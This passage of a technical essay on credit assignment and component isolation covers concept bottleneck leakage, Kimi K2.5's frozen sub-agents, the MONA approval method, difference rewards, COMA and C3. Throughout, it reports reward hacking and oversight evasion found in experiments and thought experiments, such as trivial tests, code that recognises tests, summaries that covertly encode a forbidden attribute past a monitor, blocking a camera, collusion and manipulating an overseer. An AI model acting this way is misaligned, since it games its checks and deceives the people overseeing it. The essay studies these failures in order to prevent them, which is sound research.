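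Rounding each estimate to yes or no removes most of the detail but doesn't fully prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could still carry more information about the images than expected. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model with rounded values and independent training has no leakage by definition. Both can be right. A's rounded answers may still contain accidental patterns, for instance in its mistakes, but a B trained only on experts' labels has had no chance to learn what those patterns mean.

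Researchers disagree about whether sequential training reduces leakage. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) presents it as a way to do so, because A trains without regard to the final answer. Parisini and colleagues write that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones, citing Mahinpei and colleagues (2021). Those experiments don't establish this, since they tested sequential training on digits and joint training mainly on a different task. Sequential training does stop rewarding A for passing on extra information, but it still rewards B for using any that gets through.

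#### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For concept $i$, with estimate $\hat c_i$ and true label $c_i$, their main score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the final answer. The score is above zero if A's estimate reveals more about the answer than the true label does.

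Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal even severe leakage. On one set of images, Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models, one trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both had learned the concepts and the final task perfectly. When the researchers replaced the models' concept estimates with the true values, the first model lost no accuracy and the second lost 67 percentage points.

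Giving the concepts more weight reduced leakage in the experiments but never eliminated it. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when B was a linear model and the task was not linear. In those cases, A's output changed to make up for a weakness in B, which is a mild form of cross-component credit.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual concept loss couldn't have prevented this, because it requires each of A's outputs to reveal its concept but doesn't penalize the output for revealing other things. They added a penalty for this extra information. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the output toward 3 when the concept is present and toward −3 when it is absent, so that the output varies as little as possible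 for any other reason.

On simple computer-generated images, a jointly trained bottleneck model identified an object's shape from concepts such as color and size 99.9% of the time. The strongest penalty reduced the leaked information to zero and accuracy to 24.9%, showing how much the model had depended on leakage. On everyday photographs, the same penalty reduced the measured leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Even without the penalty, models kept some information irrelevant to the final task, which again suggests that leakage doesn't require an incentive.

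The most recent results also point to continuous values as a major cause. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by giving each training image the concept labels of another image. A model that still predicts the right answer must be getting its information from something other than those labels. The paper's new model passed this test and a second one. A label-free model, which uses a vision-language model to score each image against written descriptions of concepts, leaked strongly because its B could read the answer from the exact scores.

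A low leakage score doesn't always mean the bottleneck is working. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for the ordinary model. Its score was low because it predicted the answer from the image and bypassed its concepts. By Almudévar and colleagues' measure, the same kind of design retained far more unwanted information than the ordinary model on one of their datasets.

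#### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should often want some leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that can use nothing else will be inaccurate. With only 22 of the bird attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A joint model with 500 extra values, which A could use for anything, identified 73.3%. Its concept estimates were about as good, and it responded well when an expert corrected them. When choosing a species, it also gave most weight to nearly the same concepts as the independent model.

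To do this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a second copy of B's loss, computed after replacing A's concept estimates with the true values. This teaches B to use the concepts properly and A to put the missing information into the 500 extra values. It works well if the goal is an accurate model that people can correct, but it gives up isolation entirely, because B's loss trains A to fill 500 values whose meaning no one has specified.

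A written report can carry much more information than a list of concept values. For example, if A writes a little more hesitantly about cases that resemble its past mistakes, B can learn during sequential training to respond to that tone, even though no one trained A to send a signal. A still has no incentive to steer B, so isolation still serves its main purpose, but B may act on something that an auditor reading the report would overlook. The developers could prevent this by training B on reports written by human experts. B would then be unprepared for A's habits, including its errors, and would probably make worse decisions at first.

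### Frozen sub-agents in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, uses freezing at a much larger scale. Its Kimi K2.5 model can work as a swarm, in which an orchestrator splits a task into parts, creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time, and combines their results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes this as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer coding products that run several agents in parallel, but their public documents don't show whether the companies train this coordination with reinforcement learning.

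The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. Moonshot runs the sub-agents from fixed checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, and excludes their trajectories (everything they write and do) from the training objective. The orchestrator receives their results as observations, much like the results of a web search. Only the orchestrator's weights change. Moonshot starts with small sub-agents to save computation and moves to larger ones later.

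The stated reasons for freezing the sub-agents are that training them together with the orchestrator is unstable and that a shared reward doesn't show which agent helped. Freezing them lets the orchestrator learn to coordinate them while their abilities stay fixed. As in the robotics work, the developers did this to make training work well, not for safety.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

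$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final solution. The other two address problems that appeared in training. Orchestrators tended to do all the work themselves, which Moonshot calls serial collapse, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards them for creating sub-agents. An orchestrator can exploit this by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. That term could encourage orchestrators to create very easy subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the final solution.

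Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step to assign jobs of 10, 12 and 40 steps, the total is 41. Splitting the longest job into two of 20 steps reduces the total to 21. Adding another sub-agent with a short job doesn't change it.

On wide searches, the swarm scored 79.0% and a single agent 72.8%, and the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast. These results show the value of the whole swarm, but measuring what freezing contributes would require comparing it with a swarm whose sub-agents were also trained. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test by outside researchers, K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model, but gained no more speed than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

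#### What the freezing isolates

The final result cannot change the sub-agents during this stage of training, but they keep whatever they learned before Moonshot saved the checkpoints, including from any earlier training on outcomes. If the developers later replaced them with copies of the trained orchestrator, the new sub-agents would also have what the orchestrator had learned from the system outcome.

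The orchestrator is not isolated, because its reward depends on how the sub-agents respond to its instructions. If a certain phrasing makes sub-agents skip a slow check, and skipping it usually doesn't lower the final score, training favors that phrasing. Freezing may even make such tricks easier to learn, because a frozen sub-agent responds to the same wording in the same way throughout training.

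Moonshot kept the design in at least one later version, K2.6. The help page Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* summarizes it as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach" and lists the same three kinds of reward. K2.6 can coordinate 300 sub-agents, up from 100 in K2.5. For K3, which followed in July 2026, Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page still names PARL as the training method, which suggests that the sub-agents remain frozen. It is less clear whether they are frozen in K3.1 Pro, from October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot published a launch post instead of a technical report. According to the post, reinforcement learning ran jointly across hundreds of task domains. "Jointly" here refers to the tasks, so the sub-agents could have been either frozen or trained.

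Other developers have chosen the opposite. *s$^3$* (2026) trains the members of a swarm with a shared reward while they exchange messages.

### Taking turns is still joint training

If Moonshot next froze the orchestrator, trained the sub-agents on the final result, and then went back to training the orchestrator, the procedure would be joint optimization in alternating steps. Only one part of the system would be learning at any moment, but every part would get credit for the final result.

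Freezing B keeps B's weights constant, but B still responds to each report from A. For any given weights, the cross-component term in A's gradient is therefore the same whether or not B is frozen. With a text interface, REINFORCE still rewards A for what B does with A's report.

The numerical example from the discussion of stop-gradients shows where this leads. There, A's report $a$ should be 1, B's output $wa$ should be 4, and the joint loss is $(a-1)^2 + (wa-4)^2$, with $w$ starting at 2. This time, suppose B can't raise $w$ above 3, so no accurate report will let it reach its target. The developers freeze B and train A on the joint loss until it stops improving. For a fixed $w$, the best report is

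$$a = \frac{1 + 4w}{1 + w^2}$$

which is 1.8 when $w$ is 2. They then freeze A and train B, which raises $w$ to 2.22. On its next turn A moves to 1.67, and B then raises $w$ to 2.40. The exaggeration shrinks as B gets better at compensating, but it doesn't disappear. B reaches its limit of 3 on its eighth turn, and A settles at 1.3 on its ninth. Training both at once leads to the same result, because $a = 1.3$ and $w = 3$ give the lowest joint loss available.

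In general, each turn lowers the joint loss or leaves it unchanged, and the process ends when neither component can lower the loss by changing alone. Joint training stops under the same condition, although in large networks the two procedures may reach different solutions.

Changing A's objective changes the result even with the same schedule of freezing and training. If A trains only on $(a-1)^2$, its report goes to 1 on the first turn and stays there. B raises $w$ to 3 and produces 3 instead of 4. With the exaggerated report, it would have produced 3.9.

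## Using an overseer's approval as the local objective

With isolation, the report writer, A, learns only from its local objective, which may teach it too little if it is narrow. Suppose people score A's reports only for accuracy. A report on a project's costs and a report on its deadline can be equally accurate and get the same score, even though B may need the deadline to make a good decision. Joint training would gradually teach A to include the deadline, because B's decisions would improve.

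An overseer, either a person or another AI model, can fill this gap if it understands the whole task. The overseer estimates how useful the report will be, and training rewards A according to that estimate. Paul Christiano proposed agents guided by approval in 2014. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind later developed a training method along these lines, which they named Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*, 2025).

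### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

The method applies to an agent that takes a series of steps and may earn a reward at each one. Here, writing the report is step 1 and B's decision is step 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action at step $i$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the immediate reward, the sum covers every later reward up to the last step $T$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA removes the sum and puts a forecast in its place:

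$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may consider the action's likely long-term effects, but the approval must not depend on what the action actually led to.

Suppose a report with all its caveats earns 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while a report without them earns 0.8 and 0.5. B postpones the decision after reading the report with caveats and earns 0.3, but decides promptly after reading the one without and earns 0.8. If $\gamma$ is 1, ordinary reinforcement learning adds B's reward to the accuracy reward, which gives 1.2 with the caveats and 1.6 without, so it favors dropping them. MONA adds approval to the accuracy reward instead, which gives 1.5 with the caveats and 1.3 without, so it favors keeping them.

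For components that write text, this is the masked objective from the discussion of stop-gradients, with the approval included in A's separate reward $R_A$. Farquhar and colleagues implemented it by splitting each recorded run into single steps, adding the approval to each step's reward, then training as usual.

Scoring every step, which developers often call process supervision, doesn't isolate the steps if training uses the sum of the scores, because early steps still get credit for later ones. David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, says in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025) that developers now usually train this way. Training chatbots on people's ratings of single responses, a common practice, is closer to MONA because it optimizes one response at a time.

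An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by influencing that variable. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has a control incentive over the current step's state and two rewards, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over all the later ones too. So under MONA, A gains nothing by influencing B's decision. A can still gain by making the overseer think well of its report, since the approval is one of the current rewards. The theorem assumes that the approval doesn't depend on later events, so it no longer applies if the overseer watches B decide before scoring A.

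MONA also produces an agent that does at least as well as the overseer if the approval equals the reward the overseer would expect to earn by taking over after the action. It produces an optimal agent if the approval equals the reward that the best possible agent would go on to earn. Both results assume perfect training and measure success by the same, possibly faulty, reward.

### Experiments with language models

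In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model, with fixed weights, scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it wasn't instructed to consider how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the test-writing step credit for the code's reward. Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have been too good at these problems for training to improve it.

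The experiment used ten random seeds for each method. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the test was a list already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list properly.

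It's less clear why the MONA model wrote good tests. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are also correct, so a score for correctness alone would reward them just as much. Lindner replied that MONA at least doesn't push the model toward trivial tests. He also suspected that the scoring model gave higher scores to thorough tests despite its instructions, and said the team hadn't tried scoring correctness alone. This scoring may therefore partly explain the good tests. But the same scoring model didn't prevent trivial tests under ordinary training, so cutting off the later reward clearly mattered.

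The second experiment is closer to the report writer's situation. The model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The summary was supposed to omit one attribute of the applicant, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. In the artificial data, this attribute predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70% of the time.

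Over five seeds, ordinary reinforcement learning produced more correct decisions than is possible without the attribute, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the attribute in each application, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on the attribute. The decisions of the model trained with MONA did not depend on the attribute, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

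One model performed both steps in these experiments, so rewarding its decisions could also have changed how it wrote summaries. This didn't undermine the result, but separately trained components would avoid the risk. The decision step still benefited from using any trace of the attribute that accidentally got into the summary, as B did in the frozen concept bottleneck models. Lindner guessed that stronger training might have produced this behavior under MONA as well.

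An experiment with two agents was inconclusive about whether MONA prevents collusion. The agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had a limit price that changed from one auction to the next. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to collude, with the agent that had the higher limit winning each auction for almost nothing. Under MONA, which trained on one auction at a time, they expected the agents to bid up to their limits. The agents ended up bidding up to their limits under both methods. With ordinary training, they did try colluding, and their rewards rose when they did, but the collusion never lasted.

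### A longer game and a learned overseer

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer sequences of steps in a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box earns a point, so an agent can score twice by first using a box to block the camera's view. To calculate approval, the researchers worked out the best way to play with only one box, then scored each action by how well someone playing that way could expect to do afterward.

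They then varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps over which it optimizes. With a horizon of one step, the agent played as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Random errors in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with large errors, there was some horizon at which the agent played well without blocking the camera. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, the agent could have a longer horizon without learning the trick. Developers of real systems would rarely know how many steps a trick requires.

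The same contrast appeared with neural networks, in ten training runs with each method. MONA might have worked only by keeping the agent from ever trying the trick, so Farquhar and colleagues also started training with a network that always blocked the camera. After training with MONA, the network stopped blocking it, which suggests that the change in incentives matters as well as the change in what the agent tries.

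The approval in these runs came from an ideal overseer, which real developers won't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with a learned overseer made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that the agent would play as intended, and the other the probability that it would cheat. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The table compares Heath's best run with the original team's published data.

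| Training | Played as intended | Blocked the camera to score twice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 11.9% | 0% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely finishes the task has had little opportunity to learn to cheat at it. With more training, the agent might have learned to play as intended or to block the camera.

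### Whether approval removes the incentive to manipulate

Training A on an overseer's approval removes its incentive to influence B but leaves it with an incentive to influence the overseer. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the overseer chooses the score. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that approval good enough to train a capable agent would bring back the problems of ordinary rewards.

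Part of the argument is mathematical. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. An agent trained myopically on $M$ has the same best behavior as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the long-run value of an action is its reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best next action. If the reward is $M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$ and $M$ gives the value of the next action, adding that discounted value cancels the subtracted term and leaves $M(s,a)$. Any long-term planning that helps an agent earn either this reward or $M$ therefore helps it earn the other, so training a component myopically doesn't guarantee that it will be myopic.

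This doesn't make the two methods equally risky in practice. Developers would be unlikely to write $R$ unless they already had $M$. They are more likely to reward a result, such as a passed test, which gives the agent credit for any way of reaching it.

Ngo also argued that an agent could manipulate the overseer through the overseer's own forecast. For example, an AI might write a novel one paragraph at a time, planning to fill it with propaganda in favor of AI, while the overseer scores each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If the overseer imagines the book in enough detail, the imagined propaganda may be persuasive, and the first paragraph gets a higher score for leading to it. A vague forecast would prevent this, but it is also a poor guide to difficult tasks. An overseer training an AI to build a rocket would need to know which nuts and bolts will be useful months later.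 Ngo doubted that a forecast could be precise enough to train a capable agent and still too vague to be persuasive.

Waiting for the results would make scoring easier, but it would bring back the original problem. An overseer who scores ten actions afterwards will approve of all ten if together they made the results look better than they were.

One reply to Ngo is that mistakes in approval tend to do less damage than mistakes in a reward. An agent in a boat-racing game once learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring each maneuver would have disapproved of the circling. Ngo answered that a person watching that closely could also have corrected the reward. This is true of behavior the overseer recognizes as bad. But if the overseer merely finds an action pointless, ordinary training still reinforces it when a reward follows, while MONA does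 not.

When Filan raised the example of the novel, Lindner accepted that manipulating the overseer could be an optimal strategy under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find it. Training changes a model in small steps, and each step toward manipulation would have to earn more approval by itself. Lindner thought Ngo's example starts with a model already planning against its overseer.

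Filan then described an admittedly unrealistic case in which small changes would be enough. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and agreeable. The overseer predicts that they would rate it well after trying it, takes that as a good sign, and approves of it now. A slightly stronger chemical would earn slightly more approval, so training gradually makes the chemicals stronger. Lindner had no objection to this story and described the problem as outcome reward leaking into the approval.

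According to Filan, an overseer is dangerous when it foresees that a plan will appear to succeed but not the bad means the plan will use. An overseer with less foresight has no reason to reward the plan, and one with more would reject it. Lindner thought that people would seldom have this partial foresight, though a prediction market might.

The report writer's overseer could fairly easily notice that reports without caveats lead to prompt decisions, and that prompt decisions tend to score well. If the overseer then raises the approval for such a report from 0.5 to 0.9, that report's total becomes 1.7, against 1.5 for the more accurate report. Training now removes the caveats, even though B's actual decision has no effect on A's score.

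Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. One of the safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This rules out any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. They expect it will often be better to ask whether the action will help the *agent* finish the task, which allows more ambitious plans as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful. A prediction market may forecast more accurately, but its traders could bet on a trick without telling the overseer. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still, and in the loan experiment the unwanted dependence returned when the approval came from running a frozen decision maker on the summary. Using the real final reward as the approval is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

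### Tricks within one step and moves that nobody foresees

MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step. For instance, a chatbot that flatters its user earns its reward immediately. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty was meant to discourage this. Farquhar and colleagues expect one-step tricks to be easier to detect and prevent, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer.

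The size of a step therefore matters. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. The report is a natural step for A, but a long report gives A plenty of room to persuade the overseer. Developers could score it section by section, but the overseer would then have to judge each section without knowing how the report ends.

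The method also gives up good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and training on human approval would have had difficulty producing it. Filan, who follows computer Go, wasn't sure that this example counts against MONA, because the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments to see how far it could surpass that player. Lindner expects MONA to produce systems well above human level in areas where judging an idea is easier than coming up with it, such as research proposals, but accepts that training on outcomes could go further if the reward were right.

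The theorem describes what training rewards, and a model may have goals from other sources. MONA may also accidentally reinforce the first step of a long trick if that step happens to look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of 2025 and recommended better monitoring first, except where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach a model to hide unwanted behavior instead of stopping it.

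## Scoring an output with downstream components held fixed

An overseer who approves a report has to guess what B will do with it. The developers could instead run B on the report and score what happens. To keep A from learning to steer B, they might hold B fixed during scoring. But "held fixed" can refer to how B learns, to B's weights or to B's output, and A learns to write a different report in each case.

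Suppose A can write any of three reports about the same project. The plain report includes every caveat, and B often postpones the decision after reading it. The slanted report drops some caveats, so B decides promptly. The teaching report uses odd phrasing that B currently handles badly. If B retrains on such reports, it learns to treat the phrasing as a cue to decide promptly, and its later decisions score better. The last three columns give each report's total under the three meanings.

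| Report | Accuracy score | Decision reward now | Later gain if B retrains | Total: B keeps learning | Total: B's weights fixed | Total: B's output fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |
| Slanted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | **1.8** | 1.4 |
| Teaching | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | **2.4** | 1.2 | 1.3 |

If the developers hold only B's learning procedure fixed, B keeps retraining on the reports it receives. As long as A's score also includes the later decisions, the teaching report scores higher, and training rewards A for changing B.

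*Frozen-downstream scoring* fixes B's weights, so B still responds to each report but no longer learns from it. The later gain then disappears, and the slanted report scores higher.

*Fixed-output scoring* leaves out B's response to the report as well. It computes the score using the decision B would have made on a baseline report, here the plain one. Every report then gets 0.5 for the decision, and the plain report scores highest because it is the most accurate.

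The total score of report $a$ and decision $b$ is $R(a, b)$, and the baseline report is $a_0$. Frozen-downstream scoring uses $R(a, b(a))$, and fixed-output scoring uses $R(a, b(a_0))$. In the table, fixed-output scoring ranks the reports by accuracy alone, so the developers could have left B out of the score. Fixed-output scoring is more useful when the report also affects the outcome in ways that don't involve B. For example, the team that carries out the decision may work from A's report, and fixed-output scoring can reward A for helping the team without rewarding it for influencing B.

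### Difference rewards

Much of the research on holding other components fixed aims to assign credit more precisely, and some of it began as a reaction against narrow local objectives. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) studies computer networks in which each router learns where to send data next. If each router optimizes only for its own traffic, performance can get worse for all of them.

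They illustrate this with six drivers and two roads. With three drivers on each road, everyone has a delay of 83. Then a fast link is built between the roads. Each driver takes the route that is best for them individually, so they crowd onto the same stretches and everyone's delay rises to 92. Isolating the drivers' objectives causes this increase, because no driver counts the delay they cause to others.

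Wolpert and Tumer wanted each agent to take such side effects into account without having to learn from the noisy performance of the whole network. They gave agent $i$ the reward

$$D_i = G(z) - G(\mathrm{CL}_i(z))$$

where $z$ describes everything that happens in the system and $G$ is the system outcome. The operation $\mathrm{CL}_i$ clamps the agent's action, and everything that the action affects, to a fixed value such as zero. The agent can't influence the second term, so anything that raises its own reward raises the system outcome by the same amount. The subtraction removes much of the variation that other agents cause, which makes learning easier. In simulations, routers that each chose the shortest path had costs up to 32% higher than routers trained this way.

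Later work calls rewards of this kind *difference rewards*. If we apply them to A, with B's weights fixed and the plain report as the default, we subtract 1.5 from every total. The slanted report still scores highest at 0.3, while the plain one gets 0 and the teaching one −0.3.

The result changes if the developers clamp only the report. Suppose the second term replaces A's report with the plain one but keeps the decision B actually made. For the slanted report, this gives

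$$(0.9 + 0.9) - (1.0 + 0.9) = -0.1$$

The decision reward appears in both terms and cancels, so A gets no credit for influencing B. The teaching report scores −0.2 and loses to the plain report, which scores 0. Wolpert and Tumer wanted agents to get credit for side effects, so their rule clamps everything an agent affects, which prevents this cancellation.

The routing experiments left some effects out of the clamped set, including those that passed through other routers' learning, as an approximation to keep the calculation manageable. A developer who wanted isolation could leave B out deliberately, but the cancellation is exact only when the score is the sum of one part for the report and another for the decision.

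### Comparing an action with the agent's own average

A default action can be hard to choose, and testing it takes an extra simulation. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both problems with a method called COMA. It compares an agent's action with the average of the actions that the agent might have taken:

$$A_i(s,u) = Q(s,u) - \sum_{u'_i} \pi_i(u'_i)\, Q\big(s,(u'_i, u_{-i})\big)$$

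Here $Q(s,u)$ is the expected total reward when the agents take the joint action $u$ in situation $s$, which a separate network, the critic, learns to estimate. The sum covers every action $u'_i$ open to agent $i$, weighted by its probability $\pi_i$, while the other agents' simultaneous actions $u_{-i}$ stay fixed.

Holding those actions fixed doesn't remove credit for influencing teammates, because $Q$ includes how they respond in later steps. In the report writer's case, B always acts after A, so B's response to the report is part of $Q$. Suppose B's weights are fixed and A currently writes the slanted report 60% of the time and the plain one 40% of the time. The average total is

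$$0.6 \times 1.8 + 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1.68$$

The slanted report gets an advantage of 0.12 and the plain one −0.18, so training makes slanted reports even more common.

Like the baselines described earlier, this average leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it doesn't depend on the agent's own action. For a baseline $c$, the expected contribution to the gradient is

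$$\sum_{u_i} \pi_i(u_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(u_i)\,c = c\,\nabla\sum_{u_i}\pi_i(u_i) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. COMA therefore pushes A in the same average direction as a shared reward does, with less noise along the way.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where a separate agent controlled each unit and could see only as far as its weapons reached. Across 35 training runs per method, COMA's teams won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles on four maps. Teams with the same kind of critic but an ordinary baseline won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. Agents with separate critics that used only their own observations did worse on every map.

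### Replaying a conversation from one message

COMA has to estimate what would have happened after a different move because its developers couldn't rewind StarCraft and try one. Developers can rewind a conversation between language models if they have recorded everything the models read. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes C3, a method that rewinds conversations this way to measure what each message contributed.

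C3 stops a recorded run just before an agent writes a message and samples several alternatives from that agent. It then lets the other agents finish the run from each alternative, often several times, and averages the final rewards. Each alternative's credit is its average minus the average of the others. If A's three reports were the alternatives, the slanted one would get

$$1.8 - \frac{1.5 + 1.2}{2} = 0.45$$

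while the plain one would get 0 and the teaching one −0.45.

Only the conversation before the message stays fixed. The later agents can react differently to each alternative message, and Chen and colleagues say this difference is the effect the score is meant to measure. The method keeps all the agents' weights fixed during a round of scoring and then updates them. A therefore gets full credit for steering B as it currently is, but none for how a report changes B in the next update.

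In the main tests, a Reasoner wrote a plan for a mathematics problem and an Actor wrote the solution. Chen and colleagues compared C3's rankings of alternative plans with a reference ranking based on 16 more continuations of each plan. With four continuations per plan, C3 reached a rank correlation of 0.69. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, and it still scored lower than C3 when given up to four times as much data.

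They then trained the two-agent team with C3, MAPPO and MAGRPO, using five random seeds for each. MAPPO relies on a learned critic, and MAGRPO gives every message in a run the same score.

| Training method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 3.3% | 92.9% |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 5.3% | 93.4% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 8.0% | 93.4% |

The gain is large on MATH500 and absent on the easier GSM8K. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the difference there amounts to about one problem. C3 can also require less computation. To produce eight solutions per problem, it wrote two plans and continued each four times, which took ten messages instead of the sixteen needed for eight separate runs. In a setting that allowed longer answers, it used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

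Outputs are harder to score in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message in half and checked whether the two halves ranked the alternative messages the same way. The correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. It fell mainly because the choice of opening message made almost no difference to the final result in the longest chain, though noise also increased somewhat. An early component in such a chain has little to gain from steering. That may be particular to this workflow, in which the first of the ten agents was only a Reader. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* adds that this kind of scoring takes more computation as the conversation gets longer and the number of messages grows.

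Exact credit also requires the record to contain everything that affects the later agents, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. If B consults a live website that has changed since the original run, the replay no longer shows what the alternative report would have led to.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* removes a message to score it, which is a cruder comparison than replacing it. B finds an empty space where it would normally read a report, and its reaction may have little to do with the report. Chen and colleagues prove that removal shifts the credit of all alternative messages at the same point by the same amount. This preserves their order but distorts comparisons between agents. None of these choices of comparison matters for steering, since the same report scores best in each case.

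C3's replays could also help an auditor. Chen and colleagues use them to measure influence, the mutual information between an agent's message and the next agent's response. A value near zero means the second agent is ignoring the first. A developer could run the same measurement on pairs of reports that contain the same facts in different words. High influence would then show that B responds to wording, which a steering component could exploit.

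### A searcher that serves a frozen generator

The search system *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the swarm method of nearly the same name, uses the simplest form of frozen-downstream scoring. It trains one language model, the searcher, to find documents for another, the generator, which answers the question. Training changes only the weights of the searcher, which writes queries, picks the useful documents and decides when to stop.

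Its reward is the gain in the generator's accuracy over ordinary retrieval, which simply fetches the three documents that best match the question:

$$\text{reward} = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{answer with the searcher's documents}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{answer with ordinary retrieval})$$

Jiang and colleagues trained only on questions where the second term was zero, so the searcher earned one point whenever the frozen generator answered correctly. The searcher's training signal therefore depended entirely on what the generator did with the retrieved documents. Jiang and colleagues describe search and generation as cleanly separated, which is true of the weights but not of the training signal.

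Training used about 2,400 examples, compared with 170,000 for Search-R1, an earlier system that trains one model to search and answer. The table gives average accuracy over six sets of general questions. To compare the searches alone, Jiang and colleagues gave the same frozen generators the documents that Search-R1 found.

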